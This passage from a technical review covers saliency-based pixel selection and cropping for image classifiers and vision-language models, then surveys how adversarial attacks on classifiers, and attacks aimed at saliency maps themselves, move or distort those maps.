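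Deeper saliency networks improved top-1 accuracy with diminishing returns, from 62% with six layers to 64% with ten and 65% with fourteen. The sampler added two percentage points to the 64% baseline of Inception V3, a classifier that takes a 299-pixel input.

At test time, the sampler worked from a 512 × 512 version of each photograph. Its output had about a fifth as many pixels, the same number as uniform downsampling would leave. The gain therefore comes from choosing which parts of the original those pixels represent, not from recovering detail lost in shrinking.

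Choosing pixels well also doesn't fully make up for having fewer of them. On CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the sampler raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.6% to 84.5%. Another model, DT-RAM, which processes an image in several steps, scored 82.8% with images of 224 pixels per side and 86.0% with 448. The larger version takes four times as many pixels and runs the network about twice per image. The sampler's gain was smaller on CUB-200 than on iNaturalist, perhaps because the birds already fill more of the frame.

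The sampler did best on a task where the important regions are small and always the same. The network had to estimate which point on a tablet's screen the user was looking at, using a picture from the front camera. An ordinary AlexNet missed by 5.44 cm on average, and the sampler cut this to 3.29 cm by enlarging the eyes. A purpose-built system with separate high-resolution crops of the face and each eye missed by 3.31 cm. Recasens and colleagues warn that the warping around an enlarged region could harm tasks such as reading text.

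### Choosing crops from a thumbnail

Another approach is to keep the thumbnail whole and cut a few pieces from the original at full resolution. Ranzato (2014), in *On Learning Where To Look*, tried this on handwritten digits placed at random in a 48-pixel image. A small network receives a 12-pixel copy and outputs class scores, and the system uses those scores to predict a position. It cuts a patch, or glimpse, from the original at that position, and a second network scores the glimpse. The system adds the two sets of scores to predict the class, and further glimpses can refine that prediction.

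Cutting out a patch provides no useful gradient for training its position, so Ranzato compared nine positions in a small grid around the predicted one and trained the network towards whichever gave the lowest loss. The glimpse network also trained at the position where it was most confident of a wrong answer. In a version with simpler glimpses, leaving out that step raised the error from 4.2% to 14.0%.

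With two glimpses and some fine-tuning, the error was 1.4%, the same as for a convolutional network that processed the full image with about a hundred times as much computation. The thumbnail alone was enough for a confident answer on 78% of the digits, and only 0.45% of those answers were wrong.

Ranzato also measured how much the choice of position mattered on the standard digits, which are centred in 28-pixel images. The error was 7.7% with a 10-pixel thumbnail alone, 2.0% with a glimpse fixed at the centre and 1.2% with a glimpse at a chosen position. Most of the improvement came from adding a full-resolution patch rather than from choosing its position. Centred digits are an extreme case, but the question of how much the position contributes applies to every result of this kind.

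In *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization*, Sermanet, Frome and Real (2014) moved from digits to photographs of 120 dog breeds. Their system uses a 96-pixel thumbnail only to choose a position. The classifier receives up to three 96-pixel patches around that position. These cover squares with sides equal to a quarter, half and all of the photograph's shorter side.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
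|---|---|
| Whole photograph at 96 pixels (GoogLeNet) | 58.8% |
| One glimpse, widest patch only | 70.3% |
| Whole photograph at 224 pixels (GoogLeNet) | 75.5% |
| One glimpse, all three patches | 76.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues attribute the gain from 58.8% to 70.3% to the choice of an informative region, because both systems classify a single 96-pixel image with the same kind of network. But the two images show the dog at different scales. The baseline fits the whole photograph into 96 pixels and pads the short sides, while the glimpse covers a square as wide as the photograph's shorter side. In a 400 × 300 photograph, a dog's head 60 pixels wide would be about 14 pixels wide in the baseline's input and 19 in the glimpse. Without a test of a glimpse fixed at the centre, we can't tell how much of the 11.5-point gain the difference in scale explains.

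The three-patch system used 73% as many pixels as the full GoogLeNet, counting the thumbnail, but it didn't save computation because its first layer worked more densely. Two more glimpses raised its accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.8%. The glimpses usually landed in sensible positions, on or near the dog's face, but in photographs of two dogs they often landed halfway between them. The network outputs a single pair of coordinates, which can be the average of two good positions.

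A map avoids that problem because it can have two peaks. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2019), in *Processing Megapixel Images with Deep Attention-Sampling Models*, compute an attention map from a thumbnail, treat it as a probability distribution and draw patches from it at random. If $a_i$ is the attention at position $i$ and $f_i$ the list of features that a network extracts from the full-resolution patch there, then for $N$ random draws $q$,

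$$\sum_i a_i f_i \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} f_q .$$

Computing the full sum requires processing every patch in the image, while the estimate requires only $N$ of them. The estimate is correct on average. If all the feature vectors have the same magnitude, no other way of drawing the patches gives a less noisy estimate. This guarantee covers only how closely the estimate matches the full sum, which is itself wrong if the attention is wrong.

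In one test, the images were 1,500 pixels wide and contained five handwritten digits and 50 patches of noise of the same size. The task was to name the digit that appeared three times. The 180-pixel thumbnail has 1.4% as many pixels as the image, and each 50-pixel patch adds another 0.1%. A digit in the thumbnail is about three pixels wide, too small to read, but the attention map still learned to separate digits from noise. A classifier given patches drawn uniformly at random did no better than guessing. Across three tasks, Katharopoulos and Fleuret report errors comparable to those of a method that processes every patch, with up to 25 times the speed and a thirtieth of the memory.

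### How much of the gain comes from the choice?

A selector should at least beat always choosing the middle of the image. Uzkent and Ermon (2020) made that comparison in *Learning When and Where to Zoom with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They were interested in satellite images, where a detailed image can cost around a thousand dollars and coarse ones are free.

PatchDrop divides a 224-pixel image into 16 square patches. A selection network receives a 56-pixel copy and outputs the probability of selecting each patch. One classifier then receives the selected patches, with the rest of the image blank, and another receives the small copy. If the system selects $n$ patches, the final prediction weights the first classifier's output by $n/16$ and the second's by $1 - n/16$.

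During training, a correct answer from $n$ of the 16 patches receives a reward of $1 - (n/16)^2$, and a wrong answer receives a penalty. The reward is 0.94 for a correct answer from four patches and 0.75 for one from eight. Uzkent and Ermon used reinforcement learning because there are 65,536 possible selections and no gradient through a yes-or-no choice. The network tries random selections and makes one more probable if its reward is higher than that of the selection that is currently most probable.

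| Selector | ImageNet accuracy | Patches used | Satellite accuracy | Patches used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, small copy only | 58.1% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |
| Fixed central patches (better of two orders) | 70.8% | 8 | 64.9% | 6 |
| Saliency sampler's network | 71.4% | 8 | 64.8% | 6 |
| PatchDrop | 76.0% | 7.9 | 68.3% | 5.2 |
| None, whole image | 76.5% | 16 | 67.3% | 16 |

On ImageNet, PatchDrop came within half a point of full accuracy using 49% of the patches plus a small copy of the image with 6% as many pixels as the original. Central patches alone recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost by shrinking the images. Using the learned choice of patches added another five points, so it helped even on centred photographs.

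The patches chosen by the saliency sampler's network were barely better than the central patches. The test used the network only to rank patches, without the warping step that Recasens and colleagues built it for, so the result is little evidence about the complete sampler. But it suggests that a saliency model needs training for the particular kind of selection it will make.

PatchDrop also relied heavily on a classifier that had adapted to partly blank images. Before the two networks trained together, accuracy on ImageNet with 10 patches was 60.2%, barely above the small copy's 58.1%. On the satellite images, PatchDrop scored 68.3%, compared with 67.3% for the whole image. But it had scored 67.1% with the detailed classifier alone, so the extra point probably comes from combining two classifiers, not from removing distracting patches.

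Reinforcement learning can also fail to produce a useful selector. In *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training*, Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019) examined an older system that takes five glimpses of a face without any thumbnail. After the first glimpse, the system spread the others almost uniformly over the picture. They then trained it partly on examples of good glimpses, which they found by estimating which position would most reduce uncertainty about the label. Training became faster, and the glimpses covered the important parts of the face.

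Saliency that ignores the task does less well. In *Is Bottom-Up Attention Useful for Scene Recognition?*, Dodge and Karam (2013) used models of bottom-up saliency, which mark whatever stands out in colour, brightness or texture, to help recognise which of eight sports a photograph showed. Their classifier, which predates deep networks, counted small texture patterns across the image. They could discard many of the patterns in less salient places without losing much accuracy, but neither this nor giving more weight to the salient patterns improved it.

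A plain blob in the middle of the frame was the best map for deciding what to discard. AWS, the model that had agreed best with human gaze in a survey of the time, performed poorly. Dodge and Karam point out that in a snowboarding image, the mountain and snow may reveal as much about the sport as the snowboarder does. When they kept everything but counted the patterns in salient and non-salient regions separately, accuracy improved for small training sets, and AWS gave the best results. Its maps therefore contained useful information, but discarding the background was a mistake.

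No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these comparisons on a current classifier. Dallain and colleagues came closest, but they did not compare their chosen squares with central ones. Most recent research on choosing pixels concerns vision-language models.

### Vision-language models that crop by their own attention

A vision-language model could take larger images, but it would need much more computation. Doubling each side of an image quadruples the number of patches, so attention, which compares every patch with every other, takes about sixteen times as much computation. Many recent models accept images of varying size, although *BVS* (2026) notes that the large number of tokens from a detailed image still limits their performance.

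*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) first measured how much less accurately models answer questions about small details. It grouped questions from TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, by how much of the image the answer occupied. LLaVA-1.5, which shrinks every image to 336 × 336 pixels, answered 50.7% correctly when the text filled at least 5% of the image and 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5%. Adding a hand-made crop of the text raised its accuracy on the small text to 70.0%, and raised GPT-4o's from 65.8% to 75.6%. The questions and photographs were the same with and without the crop, so the small size of the text must have caused many of the errors.

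Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models had failed to find the text or had found it but failed to read it. For each question, they divided the attention inside the box containing the answer by the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image. The ratio was above 1 in most layers, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They conclude that the models know where to look even when they answer incorrectly. This is a little too strong, because an average ratio above 1 means that the right region gets more attention than a typical region does, but the peak may still be somewhere else.

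Their cropping method, ViCrop, doesn't require any training. It can use three kinds of saliency map:

- Relative attention divides the attention under the question by the attention under a generic request to describe the image, which suppresses attention sinks like the one that Fu and colleagues later found in Qwen3-VL.
- Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's log-probability and, like Grad-CAM, drops negative values.
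- The pixel gradient is close to the original gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, with areas of flat colour suppressed.

ViCrop slides windows of several sizes over the map and finds the position where each window contains the most saliency. It then picks the size whose total saliency changes most when the window moves slightly, because the total barely changes if the window is much too large or too small. The model receives the crop along with the whole image, so it keeps the background that Dodge and Karam's classifier lost.

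| LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | No crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted attention | Pixel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 47.8% | 55.2% | 56.1% | 51.7% |
| V\* (small targets in large images) | 42.4% | 62.3% | 57.1% | 46.1% |

If we weight the three size groups by their number of questions, hand-made crops would bring LLaVA-1.5 to about 64% on TextVQA, so the best automatic crop achieved roughly half of the possible gain. On benchmarks with mostly large objects, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Crops chosen by separate tools, including the object detector YOLO, reached at most 49.4% on TextVQA, lower than crops chosen with any of the model's own maps. *CVSearch* (2026) adds that a system relying on an outside detector has no other way to find the target when the detector misses it.

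Finding the crop by relative attention took about 1.2 seconds on a graphics processor, roughly as long as generating seven words or word fragments of an answer. A single crop helps little with counting or with questions about how two distant objects relate. *VisLens* (2026) addresses this second problem by making a separate crop for each object in the question. It compares methods on response time as well as accuracy, since all of them use additional processing to improve accuracy.

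Later researchers have mostly tried to make the map more precise or to produce it with less computation. *FOCUS* (Zhong, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) builds it from the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores while it generates text, so the method works with fast implementations of attention that never output the attention weights. Zhong and colleagues report that FOCUS beat three popular cropping methods and matched ZoomEye, which searches the image step by step, with 3 to 6.5 times less computation.

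More careful cropping doesn't always help. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026) combines the attention heads that are best at locating objects, and it outperformed ViCrop on most benchmarks. But with one of its two models, cropping had effectively no effect on V\* accuracy, which was 37.17% with the crop and 37.69% without it, a difference of one answer out of 191.

A crop can even mislead the model. *LookWise* (2026) gives the example of a model asked which action a "SLOW DOWN" road sign prohibits. The right answer is "speeding", but the model answered "slow down" when given a crop of the sign. In other cases the crop contained nothing new and only took extra time. Additional detail helped most when the model's first answer had low confidence, so *LookWise* proposes cropping only then. Ranzato's digit system saved computation in much the same way.

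Current models also leave less room for improvement. *InCue* (2026) tested models that process V\* at its original resolution, using a method that hides a fraction of the image tokens, chosen by how their attention is distributed. Accuracy with this method reached at most 78.5%, below the unmodified model's accuracy under the same answer format. LLaVA-1.5 scored 42.4% on the same benchmark without a crop, so gains measured on a 336-pixel model may not carry over to newer ones.

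### When the thumbnail hides the deciding detail

A selector that receives only a thumbnail must treat two photographs the same way if their thumbnails are identical. Suppose a photograph shows a flock of gulls, one with a coloured ring on its leg, and shrinking the photograph erases the ring. The selector can still find the gulls, but however well it was trained, it cannot tell which one to enlarge because the thumbnail no longer contains that information.

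Choosing pixels from a low-resolution image may still work when the target is too small to make out, provided something larger marks its position. *Bandwidth limited object recognition in high resolution imagery* (Lopez-Fuentes, Bagdanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for reading number plates in 16-megapixel photographs without sending the whole file over an expensive satellite link. The plates are illegible at 640 × 480 pixels, but the cars are easy to find. One version of the system requests each car at higher resolution and looks for the plate there. Another predicts the plate's position directly from the small image of the car. Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues report using up to ten times less bandwidth than ordinary compression, with little loss in recognition. Their method depends on plates always being attached to cars, so it doesn't extend to small objects with nothing larger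 to mark their position, such as a key dropped on a lawn.

A patch selector has to choose more patches when the low-resolution image doesn't show where to look. PatchDrop, for example, selected more patches to maintain its accuracy when Uzkent and Ermon gave it coarser copies of the satellite images. When nothing in the thumbnail stands out, the saliency sampler instead produces a nearly flat map. The result is close to uniform downsampling, so the classifier does about as well as it would without the sampler.

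The clearest measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on V\*, whose images are all more than a thousand pixels across. To reach the 62.3% in the table above, they cut each image into blocks smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, computed a saliency map for each block and joined the maps together. When they instead computed one map from the whole shrunken image, accuracy was only 47.6%. About three quarters of the 20-point gain therefore depended on examining the image at higher resolution before choosing where to crop.

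Processing the image in blocks gives up some of the computation that a thumbnail saves. A 4,000 × 3,000 photograph needs at least 12 blocks, and relative attention requires the model to process each block twice. Step-by-step search takes a similar amount of computation, and according to *BVS*, ZoomEye often needs more than ten rounds with the model. Blocks also don't always improve results. With InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, gradient-weighted attention scored 42.4% on V\* from the whole image and 37.7% from blocks. This may be because a block's map has a peak even when the target is elsewhere, so joining the maps adds false peaks.

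## What does an attack on the classifier do to the saliency map?

The experiments so far used unperturbed images, though these were often tiny. When someone perturbs an image to fool a classifier, the effect on the saliency map depends on which network makes the map and which class the map is for. A classifier-derived map comes from the fooled network, usually for the class it now wrongly predicts. The attacker doesn't use a separate saliency model to compute the perturbation, so for that model it is only a transfer attack.

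Most of the evidence concerns classifier-derived maps, and the results are mixed. After some attacks, the map for the wrong class moves off the object, while after others it stays on the object and the map for the true class breaks up instead. Nearly all of these findings come from inspecting example images, so we know more about where maps move than about how far.

### Changing the class changes the map

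The CAM formula lets us separate the effect of the class from the effect of the perturbation. Let $a_{ki}$ be the clean activation of channel $k$ in cell $i$, $\Delta a_{ki}$ the change that the attack causes, $t$ the true class and $u$ the wrong one. The map for the predicted class then changes by

$$M'_u(i) - M_t(i) = \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{uk} - w_{tk})\,a_{ki}}_{\text{new class}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_{uk}\,\Delta a_{ki}}_{\text{new activations}}.$$

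In an invented example, a photograph shows a dog beside a sofa, and the classifier has one channel for fur and one for fabric. The "dog" class has a weight of 1 on the fur channel, and the "sofa" class has a weight of 1 on the fabric channel.

| | Fur channel | Fabric channel | Dog score | Sofa score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 2.9, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.9 |
| Attacked image | (0, 0, 2.9, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 2.9 | 3 |

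The attack changed no activation by more than 0.1, yet the map for the predicted class went from (0, 0, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 0, 0). The correlation coefficient (CC) between the two maps is −0.33. The value in the sofa's cell rose by 3, of which 2.9 came from the change in predicted class and 0.1 from the changed activations. The map for "dog" only faded slightly, so its CC with the clean map is still 1.

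If the wrong class had been another breed of dog, both classes would probably have had large weights on fur, and the map would hardly have moved. So the same attack can leave the map in place or move it to a different part of the image, depending on which wrong class the classifier predicts.

Real attacks often push the classifier well past a tie, which makes the activations matter more than in this example. In VGG-16, several layers follow the final grid, and an attack can also change the gradients that Grad-CAM uses as weights. Only one linear layer follows the grid in a ResNet, so Grad-CAM's weights are the fixed weights of the CAM formula.

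### Attacks on a few pixels and attacks on all of them

In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) compared maps for the true class with maps for the wrong class. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. They attacked it with the pixel attack, which changes a few pixels strongly and needs only the classifier's outputs, and with PGD, which changes every pixel slightly. They made gradient maps with guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer.

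| Map | Class | After the pixel attack | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | True | Hardly changes | Spreads out around the object |
| Guided backpropagation | Wrong | Moves to the altered pixels | Spreads out around the object |
| Grad-CAM | True | Hardly changes | Strongly distorted |
| Grad-CAM | Wrong | Moves towards the altered pixels or away from them | Moves close to where the true class's map was on the clean image |

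Kotyan and Vargas conclude that attacks work by diverting the network's attention to another part of the image. That fits the pixel attack but fits PGD less well, because the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class stays in the same region under PGD. They also say that PGD keeps the region of interest intact and manipulates the activations inside it. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because they judged the maps by eye and the main object in a CIFAR-10 image usually fills much of the frame, so a coarse map cannot shift far.

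The distortion of the true-class Grad-CAM map under PGD may have a more mundane explanation. Grad-CAM normally uses the gradient of the class score $S_t$, but the formula in the paper uses the gradient of the class probability $p_t$. For an activation $a$, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial a} = p_t\Big(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial a} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial a}\Big).$$

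If PGD gives the wrong class $u$ a probability near 1, the sum is close to $\partial S_u/\partial a$. The map for the true class then shows the evidence for that class minus the evidence for $u$. On the clean image, the formula subtracted the evidence for the runners-up instead. If the experiments followed the formula, the map could look badly distorted even though the evidence for the true class had barely changed.

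More recent examples are consistent with the pixel-attack results. *STROKE* (2026) attacks a ResNet-50 by drawing sparse marks over a nominal 2% of the image, with up to 10,000 queries to the classifier. The Grad-CAM map for the wrong prediction often highlights a different region from the map for the clean image.

For PGD, newer examples conflict with Kotyan and Vargas's results. The pictures in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) show the Grad-CAM maps of an ordinarily trained network scattering under PGD, often onto background or edges unrelated to the object. A network trained with SGDrop had a tight map on a dog's body in the clean image, but its map also lost the dog under attack. A map that is sharp on a clean photograph is therefore not necessarily stable. These photographs, which include a cat and a person examining an animal, have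 more background than a CIFAR-10 image, so more of the image can supply evidence for a wrong class.

The strength of the attack also affects how far the map moves. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) follows Grad-CAM maps as the attack grows, using a robustly trained network built to learn new classes from a handful of examples. From $\epsilon = 0.05$ to 0.15, the brightest area stayed roughly in place even though accuracy fell. At 0.20 it began to drift on the images of a sail, a dome and a piano, and at 0.25 it had shifted noticeably on all the images shown. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.20 is 51 of the 255 brightness levels, which a person would easily notice.

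### When the map stays on the object

Gu and Tresp attacked VGG-16 with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. They found that most methods' saliency maps looked the same before and after an attack. A map that hardly depends on the class will stay the same whatever the classifier predicts, so this stability isn't evidence of robustness.

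Guided backpropagation can produce maps that look alike for different classes. It passes only positive gradients backwards, and only through units that were active, so many pixels receive a value of zero. Gu and Tresp took photographs containing several kinds of object, made a map for each kind, and found that nearly all the zero pixels were the same across the maps. The maps' average values differed by up to 80%, but researchers usually rescale each map before displaying it, which hides the difference.

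To recover it, Gu and Tresp divide each map by its total and then subtract. If $s^k$ is the map for the class to be explained and $s^m$ the map for the class to compare it with, the new map is

$$D_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{\sum s^k} - \frac{s^m}{\sum s^m}\right),$$

computed separately for red, green and blue. Suppose that a vulture's head, its wings and the sky have values of (5, 4, 1) in the map for "vulture" and (2, 2.5, 0.5) in the map for "kite". Subtracting them directly would leave nothing for "kite", because all its values are smaller. As shares of their totals, the maps are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the difference for "kite" is (0, 0.1, 0), which marks the wings.

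The numbers are invented, but Gu and Tresp observed this pattern in a real photograph of a vulture. The modified map highlighted the head when an attack failed, and the wings when an attack succeeded and the classifier labeled the bird a "kite". Ordinary guided backpropagation highlighted all the prominent features of the picture in both cases. Because the wings are part of the bird, a map can change which features it shows as the basis for the decision and still pass a test of whether it locates the object.

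Some of this movement comes from the subtraction. $D_k$ and $D_m$ can never highlight the same colour value of the same pixel, because one is zero wherever the other is positive. If an attack swaps the two classes, the modified map has to move even if neither original map has changed. A separate test is better evidence that the modified map reflects the decision. When Gu and Tresp altered the highlighted pixels, the classifier recovered more of its accuracy.

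Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, give one of the few numerical comparisons. They attacked EfficientNetV2B0, a small convolutional classifier, and compared its maps with masks of the object that a segmentation model had drawn. They tested three methods:

- Grad-CAM.
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of the image.
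- LIME, which alters the image many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% under FGSM and to 45.50% under BIM, but the overlap between the maps and the masks barely changed. The root mean square error, the typical difference between a map and its mask, also barely changed.

Nur and Sadat suggest that these measures may not be sensitive enough to reveal an attack. That is plausible, since overlap with a mask measures only location. They also kept only pictures with a single object and a clean mask, which would have hidden some movement because a wrong class had fewer other things to highlight. The attacks didn't aim for any particular wrong class, so many of the mistakes may have been between similar animals. Even under BIM, nearly half of the images kept the right label. If the averages cover every image, those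 images dilute any change in the rest.

### Can a map find the altered region?

A saliency map that no longer highlights the object can't be used to locate it, but it may highlight the pixels that caused the mistake. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) tested this in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* by confining each attack to a known region. They took 112 new photographs, so that none could have been in the classifier's training data, and divided each into regions by colour. They then used BIM to attack up to ten of the largest regions in each photograph, one at a time, stopping each attack once the Inception V3 classifier labelled the image "wolf spider". After they discarded the failed attempts, 608 attacked images remained.

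Göpfert and colleagues compared LIME with guided backpropagation and the plain gradient map. LIME scores superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They selected LIME's top superpixel, then its top two, and so on up to twenty, and each time selected the same number of pixels with each of the other two methods. They scored each selection against the attacked region with the Jaccard index, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the selection and the attacked region each cover 5% of the image, a random selection scores about 0.03.

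| Method | Average rank by Jaccard index (1 is best, 3 is worst) |
|---|---|
| LIME | 1.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 |
| Gradient map | 2.58 |

Leaving ties aside, an average rank of 1.36 means that LIME came first in at least 64% of the comparisons. All three methods found a substantial part of the altered region and clearly beat a random selection. But the ranks don't measure how large the overlaps were, so the best method could still have missed much of the region.

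Göpfert and colleagues credit LIME's lead to its focus on meaning rather than on raw gradients. I think shape matters more. LIME selects whole patches that follow colour edges, as the attacked regions do, although the two come from different segmentation algorithms. A gradient map selects scattered pixels, so it leaves holes even when it highlights the right area. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* argues more generally that such comparisons are difficult because LIME works with groups of pixels.

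The same paper (2022) still treats adversarial examples as a useful source of ground truth, because the perturbation caused the prediction to change.

The test also requires an attack confined to part of the image. Ordinary FGSM or PGD changes the whole image, so there is no specific region for the map to highlight. For patch attacks, *IAP* (2025) proposes counting how often Grad-CAM's highest point falls outside the patch. If the patch covers 5% of the image, a point chosen at random would fall outside it 95% of the time, so the count should be compared with that baseline.

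### Vision transformers

Some saliency maps for vision transformers don't depend on a class, which helps to separate the two terms of the CAM equation. One example is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace how information from each patch reaches the output. An attack can therefore change a rollout map only by changing the attention. Gradient attention rollout weights the attention by gradients for a chosen class, so its map can also change because the prediction has changed.

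In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to three vision transformers and reported that attention regions differ between attacked and normal images. The attacks were strong enough for a serious test, since PGD cut the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 79.34% to 4.10% and Patch-Fool, altering only one patch, cut it to 24.61%.

Measurements of faithfulness are less settled. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats a 2024 study that tested saliency maps under PGD attacks of several sizes. Both studies removed parts of an image in order of their importance on the map and tracked the classifier's accuracy. The ranking of the methods held up, but the size of the attack mattered less than in the original study. The repetition used only part of the original data, so the two sets of numbers aren't fully comparable.

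An attacked image can also have a fairly ordinary attention map. *PA-Attack* (2026) compares two attacks on the vision encoder of a vision-language model, the part that turns the image into tokens. In a photograph of a meal, an older attack narrowed the attention to the plate, whereas the new attack left it spread over the plate and the food. An attacker can instead target the map, as in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), where the map changes but the predicted class stays the same.

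### Maps from a separate saliency model

A separate model that predicts human gaze or salient objects has no class to switch, so only the changed pixels can affect its map. The linear example from Goodfellow and colleagues suggests how much protection this gives. There, a perturbation that matched the sign of every weight shifted the output by about 10.5. If the signs are unrelated to the saliency model's weights, most of the contributions cancel. For $n$ weights of equal size $m$, the typical shift is

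$$\epsilon m \sqrt{n} = 0.007 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.03.$$

Real saliency models probably fall between these extremes, because their features often resemble the classifier's. Even a perfectly stable map from such a model can't explain the classifier's mistake, since it contains no information about what the classifier did.

Fernandez's *On the Salience of Adversarial Examples* (2019) is usually cited for the claim that some visual saliency models remain effective under attack. The paper's bibliographic record doesn't specify the models, attacks or measures, so it isn't enough to check the claim. A small drop in CC would be much more impressive if the attack targeted the saliency model itself than if it were a weak FGSM attack on another network. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much an attack on a current classifier changes the map of a separate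 saliency model.

Keeping the two networks separate protects the saliency map only if the attacker doesn't target the map itself. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, Che, Borji and colleagues (2019) attacked deep saliency models directly, with only partial information about the model.

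## How far can an attack aimed at the map itself move it?

An attack aimed at the saliency map can move it off the object without visibly changing the image or changing the predicted class. Nothing in the classifier's output then shows that the map has changed. An attack on the predicted class changes the map only as a side effect, and the wrong label may reveal it.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks aimed at the saliency map itself. Their example is a doctor who uses a saliency map of a malignant tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. Even if the diagnosis is right, a misleading map could lead the doctor to biopsy the wrong place.

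### Moving a gradient map

Let $I(x)$ be the map for image $x$, and let $D$ measure how much two maps differ. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged predicted class.}$$

The first condition means no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Ghorbani and colleagues also rescale every map so that its cells add up to one, because otherwise an attack could score well by making the whole map stronger or weaker without moving it.

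They tried three versions of $D$:

- The top-$k$ attack lowers the combined share of the $k$ cells that scored highest on the clean map.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average position weighted by saliency, as far as it can.
- The targeted attack raises the share of a region that the attacker has picked.

Suppose a row of four cells has a clean map of (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) and an attacked map of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The share of the third cell, the highest in the clean map, falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the centre of mass moves from position 2.8 to 2.5, and the share of the second cell rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The three measures don't always change together. An attack that split a central peak equally between the two ends of a row would lower the peak's share but leave the centre of mass unchanged.

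In their main test, Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the gradient map and two related methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier, had labelled correctly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a reference image and the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the photograph and the reference. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the photograph with those on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels.

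The baseline was random noise that moved each colour value up or down by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Even with this noise, the thousand highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three kinds of map. The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation far more, without changing the predicted class or significantly changing the classifier's confidence.

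Top-1000 overlap is a strict score, though, because a thousand pixels are about 2% of a 224 × 224 map, and a high value that shifts one pixel sideways counts as lost. A map can therefore have low overlap and still highlight the object. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise disturbed small areas of the map but did not substantially change its overall shape. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change best. The mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes, although the top-$k$ attack did about as well on the other two scores.

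In the clearest example, the targeted attack made all three maps highlight a cloud above a truck, while the classifier still correctly labelled the photograph "trailer truck". This attack has no average result because someone has to choose a suitable region in each photograph.

Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, probably because the attacker has to change the gradient at many points between the reference image and the photograph. In a smaller test on 100 images, the attack also succeeded against deep Taylor decomposition, which does not use gradients directly. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM, so they don't measure how far an attacker could move a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

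Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the attacked maps are still correct in one sense. Before and after the attack, a gradient map shows which pixels the class score is most sensitive to at that exact image. The attack changes that sensitivity. But a map that is correct in this sense doesn't help the doctor, who wants to know which part of the tissue looks malignant, not which pixels would matter after an invisible change.

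### Why the map can turn while the output stays level

An attacker can change a gradient map without changing the class score if they can find a short path along which the score stays constant. The class score is like the height of a hill, and the gradient map is like the uphill direction. A walker who follows a contour line a quarter of the way round the hill stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns by 90 degrees. The walk is short if the hill is small and sharply curved.

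If a classifier scores two-pixel images with $S = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the images (3, 4) and (4, 3) both score 25. But the gradient is (6, 8) at the first image and (8, 6) at the second, so the more important pixel switches from the second to the first. If the score were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and no perturbation could move the map.

For a small perturbation, two approximations describe what happens to the score and to its gradient:

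$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla S(x+\delta) \approx \nabla S(x) + H\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. The attacker wants $\nabla S \cdot \delta$ to be close to zero and $H\delta$ to be large.

Ghorbani and colleagues first worked out the size of the effect for a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a curved function. The relative change in every entry of the gradient is

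$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\; g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

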